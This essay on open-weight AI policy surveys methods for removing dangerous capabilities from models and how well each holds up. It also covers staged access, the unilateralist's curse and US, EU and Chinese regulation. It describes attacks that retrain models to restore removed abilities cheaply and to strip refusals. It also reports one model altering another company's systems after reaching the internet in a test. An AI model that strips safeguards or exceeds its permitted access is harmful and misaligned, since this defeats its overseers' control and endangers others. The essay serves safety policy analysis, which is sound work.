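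The Code's rule also has weaknesses. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can qualify as a reference without the full assessment, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A closed reference model could also mislead the developer of an open one, because the two might have equal scores even though the closed model has filters and monitoring and anyone can retrain the open one. The Code requires companies to consider such differences in safeguards, so a closed model should rarely count as a safe reference for an open one. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code also encourages their developers to put more effort into safeguards and documentation beforehand.

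### Access between open and closed

DeepSeek's tiers determine how much scrutiny a model needs before its weights become public. Özcan and colleagues propose a different kind of tier, in which riskier models go to fewer people. They do not number their tiers or attach thresholds to them, but they describe several levels of access:

- Public download, which they expect to remain appropriate for most models
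- Download by approved researchers, for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value
- Use in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights
- No outside access, if a model is too dangerous for any of the above

The second level works like medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give vetted researchers access to sensitive records if they agree to protect them. Weights are harder to protect in this way. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. A developer can't take back a leaked model any more than a published one, so if it lets a thousand researchers download a model, it has to trust all of them and the security of their computers.

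Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay with the developer. They can support much of the research that depends on a model's internal activity, if the developer lets researchers read and alter it. But someone has to pay for the computing, check the users and monitor what they do. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers committed to openness should be prepared to bear those costs.

Neither form of restricted access would much help companies and governments that want a smaller gap for reasons of price, privacy or independence, because they need a copy they can run themselves or rent from competing hosts. A restricted model is still closed to them, so the gap they face is between the leading proprietary models and the best model anyone can download.

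## Releasing a model without its dangerous capabilities

A developer could try to remove the few abilities that make a model too dangerous to publish, then release the rest to everyone instead of restricting access to the whole model. The released model might be near the frontier in coding and translation but years behind in virology.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, define success with two conditions, which in simplified form are

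damage to useful abilities ≤ *ε*

dangerous ability after the worst attack costing at most *B* ≤ *τ*

The developer chooses the limits *ε* and *τ*, and *B* is the attacker's budget. The second condition requires *tamper resistance*, meaning that the removal survives deliberate retraining. The condition must include a budget because an attacker with enough money could train a new model from scratch, which no change to the weights can prevent.

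### Filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In *data filtering*, the developer finds documents on a dangerous subject in the training text and deletes them before training, so the model never learns from them.

*Unlearning* starts with a finished model. In a common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the developer feeds the model text on the dangerous subject and adjusts the weights to push the resulting internal activity towards a random pattern. The developer also feeds it ordinary text and penalises any change in the activity that text produces. RMU takes far less computation than a new training run.

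*Tamper-resistant training* adds simulated attacks to training. The developer retrains a copy of the model on dangerous text, measures how much of the dangerous ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. The developer repeats this cycle many times.

Defences added after training have a poor record. Their inventors often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps (single adjustments of the weights) when other researchers attacked them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that newer defences built specifically against retraining are still brittle. Earlier results are also hard to compare because each study chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses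 this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

Proud and Fram tested unlearning on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one experiment, they tried to make Alibaba's Qwen3-8B forget the programming language Perl without damaging its Python or Bash. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six steps, which left almost no room to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model got worse at Bash before it had forgotten enough Perl. Editing a single layer did not damage the other languages, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl ability in all five runs.

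Facts also survived unlearning. After the deepest edits, models completing geography sentences ranked the right answer first in only 47 to 60% of them. When Proud and Fram instead asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the same models identified the right one every time. A developer that tested only sentence completion would have thought much of the knowledge was gone.

None of the methods was both selective and durable. Proud and Fram's employer, Reflection, supports open weights, so this negative result runs against its interest. The result also matters for policies such as DeepSeek's, which lists removing a dangerous ability as an option when a model fails its tests. By then the model has learned the material, and filtering the training data would mean training it again.

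### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers tried to train a language model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virus genetics. The questions are fairly harmless but test knowledge related to biological weapons.

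Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. Software then searched every training document for the terms, and the more than 90% that contained fewer than two of them passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. An article that merely mentioned pathogens could therefore still pass.

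Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more blocked terms, without using the classifier, and removed 8 to 9% of documents. A milder filter used the classifier during the last stage of training and dropped about 5% of the documents in that stage.

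A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge, school and college biology, common sense and reading.

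The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on the kind of papers the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text also didn't increase their knowledge of the dangerous subjects. The same text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on those subjects.

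Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking blocked this kind of attack, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences worked against an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

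O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. Long projects in which the model has to work out what to search for are more worrying. Human novices search less well than experts, and the same may be true of a model that lacks the background knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

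Ten thousand steps of retraining is also a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in chip rental. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for a hundred steps could almost certainly continue for thousands. They think the harder part may be obtaining good training text. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect. This difficulty would hinder an amateur far more than a state laboratory with its own experts and papers.

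### Later experiments and larger models

A document filter misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. The developers of GPT-2 noticed a similar problem when the model learned some French from phrases scattered through English text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. In models with up to 1.8 billion weights, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

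At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering out whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and did not get noticeably worse in other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, probably because they otherwise learn more from specialised text.

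Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also made use of the documents that a filter throws away. A normal training step changes the weights *w* to reduce the model's error on the text it is reading. Every 50 steps, Glarou and Jaggi added a step in the opposite direction on medical documents. In the simplest form the two steps are

*w* → *w* − *η* × (slope of the error on kept text)

*w* → *w* + *cη* × (slope of the error on deleted text)

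where *η* is the size of a normal step and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The second step makes the model worse at medicine, and the normal steps in between repair most of the damage to everything else. With about a billion weights, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, and one with filtering followed by RMU needed 0.15 million.

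The twentyfold improvement over filtering starts from a very small number, and even two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The 0.10 million for filtering alone is far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can probably pick up quickly without learning many facts. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions. Neither experiment measured whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous project.

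Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most such sequences are public, so having to find them gives little protection. The cost of recovery rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

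Another approach is to have the model learn a dangerous subject in a part that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject from the training data. One training run can therefore produce a full version for approved users and a reduced version for publication.

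Removing modules also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When half the training text had no label, a filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for a model with its modules removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) had also found that confining a subject to chosen weights removes it better than filtering does when some labels are wrong. Labelling errors are unavoidable in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents, so this may be a significant advantage.

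Both of those methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from finished *mixture-of-experts* models, in which only a few of many components, called experts, process each token. They added new experts, trained the model to route hazardous text to them, and then deleted those experts. In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by 48.4 points, while the score on a broad test of general knowledge changed by less than three.

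Jin and colleagues also report that the removal lasted through 250 million tokens of further training. The score on WMDP-Bio rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 44.1% to 78.3% after RMU. But the removable experts stayed attached during that training and could absorb hazardous knowledge. The researchers deleted them only at the end. An attacker would retrain the model after the deletion, so these figures do not measure how well the published version resists tampering.

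The largest language model that any of these teams trained from scratch on filtered text has 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2. The trend with size is encouraging, but larger models may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless considers two techniques most important for open-weight models, choosing the training data and auditing the model with testers who can retrain it.

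### Why filtering removes facts better than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. For example, a model trained without the papers that report which mutations let a particular flu virus spread through the air is unlikely to guess them. Filtering may work less well on tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on rare facts. Models trained on text filtered for toxic language have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text, perhaps because they never learned to recognise what they should avoid.

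Most hacking ability is closer to a general skill. A developer can delete descriptions of known attacks, but a model finds new flaws by working out what a program really does, which it learns from ordinary code. Programmers need the same skill to fix bugs. Roland and colleagues tested their cybersecurity module by measuring how well the model predicted security papers. They did not ask it to break into anything, so their results leave open whether hacking ability can be separated. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking as an open problem. The Perl experiment suggests this may be hard, since even two programming languages were difficult to separate after training.

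Persuasion is probably even harder to remove. A model can learn it from speeches, advertisements, novels and family arguments, and a model trained on none of these would write badly. Loss of control depends on a model's ability to plan, operate computers and predict what people will notice, and users want all of these abilities in a model that works unattended. Removing stories about rebellious machines from the training data might change how a model tends to behave but would leave these abilities intact.

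Filtering may not remove even rare facts for good, because a model with a strong grasp of general science might reconstruct some of them. Casper and colleagues say researchers cannot yet predict when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless text. A filter that is good enough today could therefore fail in a later model trained on the same documents.

### Sorting capabilities by four questions

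A developer can decide what to do about each ability by asking four questions:

1. Can the developer separate it from the rest of the model?
2. How much does it help an attacker, compared with what the attacker already has?
3. How long would an adequate defence take?
4. What legitimate use would people lose without it?

If an ability gives attackers little help, the developer can publish it and skip the other questions. If it gives them a lot of help and is separable, removing it is worth trying, and the fourth question determines who should still get the full version. If such an ability is inseparable, the developer has to decide whether and when to publish the whole model. A short defence time favours delaying publication, while a long one may mean keeping the weights private for years.

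The table applies this to an imagined open-weight model near the frontier. The entries are rough judgements, and tests of a real model could change them.

| Capability | Separable? | Help to an attacker | Time to defend | Legitimate use lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology methods | Largely, by filtering, though retraining may restore them | Potentially enormous | Years | Vaccine and virus research | Remove, and give vetted scientists hosted access |
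| Finding software flaws | Hardly, because it is part of coding | Large | Months for well-run software, longer elsewhere | Security testing and repair | Keep, but delay the weights while defenders patch |
| Cryptanalysis | Known attacks yes, mathematical skill no | Enormous if it breaks a cipher in use | Years | Testing new encryption | Withhold the model if it finds practical breaks |
| Mass persuasion | Hardly, because it is part of writing | Uncertain, mainly greater volume | Unclear | Teaching, campaigning and advertising | Keep unless tests find a large effect |
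| Self-replication | Hardly, because it is part of running computers | Uncertain, and the model could act without an attacker | Unknown | Automated server management | Withhold the model if it can do this reliably |
| Ordinary coding | No | Some, mostly indirect | Varies | Very large | Publish |
| Translation | Partly, by leaving out languages | Small | Short | Very large | Publish |

The rows for coding and software flaws conflict because a developer cannot release the first ability without the second. An open model that is excellent at programming will also be capable of hacking, so the developer has to withhold its weights until defences against hacking are ready. Removing the model's knowledge of virology would still shorten that delay.

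Removing papers on code-breaking from the training data would offer little assurance, because a filter cannot remove an attack that nobody has written down. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were new discoveries. Removing the underlying mathematics would ruin the model for many other purposes.

The questions assume a human attacker, so they fit self-replication badly. A model that can copy itself to other machines and tends to do so could cause harm even if its owner is careful, so its tendencies matter as well as its abilities.

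Even in virology, removal does not reduce the risk to zero. If retraining requires $100 and a suitable collection of papers, the safeguard stops only people who lack the papers or the skill. The developer therefore still needs to test the model by retraining it as an attacker would before judging it safe, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the most dangerous biological data could make retraining harder. Their models did not easily learn about one family of viruses from data on others, so withholding a few datasets might help.

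### What defenders and scientists lose

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who would use it well. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Filters also remove harmless material. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted every document with two blocked terms, whatever its subject, and Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology when they lost medical knowledge. If removal worked for software, the objection to it would be even stronger there, because defenders need a model that can find flaws in order to fix them.

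A developer can offer the full model to approved scientists through its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant, in which a hosted model without the dangerous knowledge can search a library of sensitive papers when a trusted user asks. Both options make virologists depend on the developer again in the subject where open weights would matter most to them.

A virologist could also retrain the published model on papers their laboratory already has. For the small models tested so far, this would take few resources. The option to retrain weakens the objection, but it weakens the safeguard to the same extent, because retraining takes the same resources whatever the user intends.

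*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different objection, that the tools that delete virology from training data can also delete a historical event or a political viewpoint. Better classifiers make it easier to remove abstract ideas as well as particular words. Someone who manipulates public text could also influence models trained by other companies without those companies knowing. Users could judge a filter more easily if the developer published which subjects it removed and how. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their training data, but none said precisely what they had removed.

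## Government rules and the problem of one developer holding back

A developer that filters its training data or delays a release controls only its own models. If another company can build a model with the same dangerous ability and publishes the weights, everyone can have that ability anyway. The least cautious developer able to release it therefore sets the limit for all the others. If developer *i* can first publish the ability in month *cᵢ* and holds it back for *hᵢ* months, the ability becomes open in month

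*T* = min(*cᵢ* + *hᵢ*)

where min means the smallest value among all the developers.

### An example with three developers

Suppose three invented companies can each build a model that finds serious software flaws.

| Developer | Able to publish | Holds back for | Would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 |
| Birch | Month 3 | 6 months | Month 9 |
| Cedar | Month 5 | 0 months | Month 5 |

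Anyone can download the ability from month 5, when Cedar publishes it, whether Aster waits one year or five. If Aster had published immediately, the ability would have been open in month 0, so Aster's waiting delayed open access by five months. If defenders started work in month 0 and needed eight months, that delay would cut their exposure from eight months to three.

Persuading Cedar to wait a year would gain only four more months, because Birch would then publish first, in month 9. Delaying the first release to month 12 would require both Birch and Cedar to wait longer. One company's restraint therefore helps most when it is far ahead and few others can follow. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, its nearest open rival was probably Amazon's Ergo, which came out 27 days later and was about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro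 might have given defenders a few more months, but probably not years.

Even developers who all want to avoid harm face this problem, because they can misjudge a model. Suppose each has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers publishes it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three developers and 65% for ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the *unilateralist's curse*. Real developers use similar tests and tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance would rise more slowly as developers are added.

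A developer that waits also loses customers to competitors that publish sooner. A government can remove this disadvantage among developers in its territory by making them all wait, but developers abroad can still publish first.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The United States faced this difficulty in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

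On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights. Their best argument was that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can examine and adapt. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure, and that outsiders may not notice when one of those models goes wrong. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

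Many signatories sell chips or hosting to people who run open models, so they had a financial reason to oppose restrictions. Google's and OpenAI's support is harder to dismiss as self-interest because their main models are closed. Both signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. However, signing did not commit either company to publishing its best models.

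Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. He predicted that if they dominated, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and it favours a mix of open and closed models. Mozilla found that open models earned only about 4% of revenue in July, which suggests they had not yet taken much income from closed developers.

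Anthropic did not sign the letter. In his reply, published by Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures:

- Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China
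- Action against industrial-scale distillation
- Mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two measures mainly address Amodei's greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret. The third measure addresses misuse and loss of control. He wants models tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from startups and universities.

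Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered that he opposed a ban, which would shield American companies from competition. That answer is incomplete, because chip controls and action on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics consider the company an awkward opponent of distillation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of self-interest is weakest for the mandatory tests, which Anthropic would have to pass too.

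Both sides rejected a ban and wanted targeted action against unlawful copying of closed models. They differed more over when restrictions should begin. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release to decide whether restrictions are needed. Waiting for demonstrated harm can be reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can still withdraw it, but if the weights are published, the evidence may come only after everyone who wants the model has a copy.

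### The American testing framework

President Trump ordered a voluntary testing programme for frontier models on 2 June. The order explicitly ruled out its use to create a mandatory licence for publishing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The same directive would not have worked on a model whose weights were already public.

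The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review, and that the text explicitly rules out any reading that restricts open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the vetting policy would not apply to open-weight models at all. These accounts differ slightly, since a rule could leave released models alone and still ask developers to test them before release. As of October, the framework was still secret and outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

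One reason for an exemption is that a voluntary programme gives the government little power over companies in China. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more afraid of an oligopoly in closed AI than of Chinese competition. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to the campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies.

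MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he argues that this is no reason to skip testing. He gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems after reaching the internet during a security test because an outside tester had misconfigured the environment. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the new version could avoid government review because Meta intends to give up control of it. A developer worried that a review would delay its launch could even choose open weights to avoid the review.

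Supporters of the exemption argue that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that the risk of removal is no reason to omit safeguards. A stronger reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Some critics also object to the framework's reviews themselves. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI limited the first preview to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The think tank fears that a president could secretly use this power to favour a political ally or a company in which he has a financial interest. It wants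 Congress to pass a law that allows temporary restrictions on dangerous models, including open ones, but requires disclosure and lets companies challenge the restrictions in court. The case for these protections is just as strong if officials decide which weights may be published, because a secret refusal could suppress a harmless competitor.

In October, the Department of Homeland Security announced that a late-July order had removed DeepSeek from U.S. federal agencies, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order may protect government data, but it does not change what an attacker can download.

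### The EU's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts developers of open models from some requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from these duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Those based outside the EU also do not need a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

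Public weights alone do not qualify a model for the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use, for example by requiring a separate agreement for businesses above a certain size. Kimi K3's licence has such a clause for large hosting businesses, according to Sharma, so K3 probably does not qualify. GLM-5.2 is more likely to qualify because it uses the permissive MIT licence.

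The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across society. The law presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public.

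A threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth as much computation, and that only Claude would exceed the threshold. R1 could still be designated, because the Commission can also consider other grounds, including a model's abilities and number of users. But officials must first notice the model and assess it, perhaps after its release.

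Gomes identifies another gap. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which the Commission's guidelines generally define by a threshold of computing power. Removing a model's refusals takes only minutes and a few dozen examples, so a very dangerous change can fall far below the threshold. Lowering it would burden many people who make harmless modifications, while anyone removing refusals for criminal purposes would probably ignore the law anyway.

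The Act covers foreign developers that make models available in the EU, including through public downloads. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it some influence over a company such as Alibaba that sells services in Europe, but much less over a laboratory with no European assets or customers. Withdrawing a model also does not delete copies already on private machines. The duties are therefore easiest to enforce before publication, against developers that want access to the European market.

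### China's red lines and export rules

China's rules matter most for open weights at present because most leading open developers are Chinese. If Beijing required all of them to wait, that could delay a dangerous ability more than any one laboratory's promise. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, and therefore did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

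The main Chinese framework for frontier risks is voluntary. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in 2025, and DeepSeek later used its red-line categories. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment when a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and suspend deployment or development when it crosses a red line, which marks intolerable risk. Each company decides for itself whether it has crossed a line, and no regulator punishes companies for ignoring the framework.

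Some Chinese scholars want binding limits. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators, submit frontier technology to security assessments and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. These ideas had support in the state media by late July but were not law.

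Openness serves several of China's national interests. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and open releases let developers around the world improve the companies' models. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products, and let ministries and banks run models offline without a foreign supplier. A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such large models. That argument is weaker for smaller models such as GLM-5.3, and it doesn't apply to attackers who rent machines or need only a few answers.

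In October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. A large model would be covered if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, had more than two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten for ability, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Kimi K3 would meet the size criterion, with 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, so it would be covered only if it met one of the other two criteria.

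Neither model would necessarily face a delay, because the draft automatically licenses open-source technology as soon as the exporter reports it, and technology that is already public is exempt. The tightest restriction is a ban on exporting models trained on China's "core data", so the draft seems to protect state secrets more strictly than it protects foreigners from dangerous models. However, the commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one purpose and mentioned systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The reporting requirement could also become a real check if officials later gained the power to refuse licences.

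Beijing may still go further. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that officials discussed limits on foreign access to both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer. Such limits would widen the gap for everyone outside China, including users of harmless models. They would reduce risk only if the government chose which models to restrict based on their danger rather than their commercial or strategic value.

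### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed AI models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang found no replacement rule by August 2026.

A control on closed weights makes it illegal to send the file to certain people and gives the developer a reason to guard it. Once the weights are on a public website, there is no single sender whom a licence requirement could stop. Extending the control to open models that have not yet been published would require developers to check who downloads them. An essay in Just Security objects that this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Sharma says a ban on downloads might not be lawful, and notes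 that Congress has so far restricted only what the government itself buys and uses.

MacCarthy thinks governments could still enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests. Most people get weights from repositories such as Hugging Face or run them on rented machines, and the American government can regulate both. Like other removals from hosting sites, a ban would deter ordinary companies and casual criminals more than determined attackers.

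Acting before publication is more promising because the government can compel the developer to keep the file secret. But an American rule covers only models under American jurisdiction, and according to another essay in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models. In the three-developer example, a ban on Aster and Birch would change nothing if Cedar were abroad and ready to publish in month 5. A test that stops only dangerous releases would have the same weakness but would let American companies keep publishing everything else.

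### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the American government support open models instead of withdrawing from the field. The government would promise a fixed payment to any American laboratory that published a model meeting set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no share in the company. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. He also wants some agencies to prefer secure American open models when they buy AI, and he wants developers of closed models to sell open developers the right to distil them.

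Such a payment could make up for the revenue a developer loses by publishing its weights. It could also reduce the incentive to cut corners, because an unsafe model would earn nothing from the programme. The right to distil would help honest developers catch up without using fake accounts. However, distillation could transfer dangerous abilities along with useful ones, so the seller might have to exclude answers about subjects such as virology, and the buyer would still need to test the distilled model.

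A good, safe open model might draw ordinary users away from a less safe one. Sharma similarly argues that developing countries want models they can control and are more likely to adopt American ones that come with affordable computing and financing. She compares this with telecommunications, where Chinese state credit helped countries buy expensive Huawei equipment they then came to depend on. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs reached $4.98 billion. Models are easier to replace than base stations, though less so once a government has built its software and training around them.

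None of this stops a criminal from choosing the less safe model. Public funding would also increase the number of developers able to release models with dangerous abilities, so a weak safety standard could worsen the problem of the least cautious developer. The government would have to test what attackers could do with a model after retraining it, and methods for removing dangerous abilities are not yet reliable enough to assume that many frontier models would pass. For now, it would be safer to spend public money on models below the red lines and on research into safeguards that survive retraining.

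### What a common limit would need

Governments could solve the three-developer problem by requiring Aster, Birch and Cedar all to wait until defences were ready or the dangerous ability was gone. Not every country would need to take part at first. By one count that Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and Britain produced one each. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most developers near the frontier.

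The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy favours cooperation on narrow, technical subjects, even while the countries disagree about trade.

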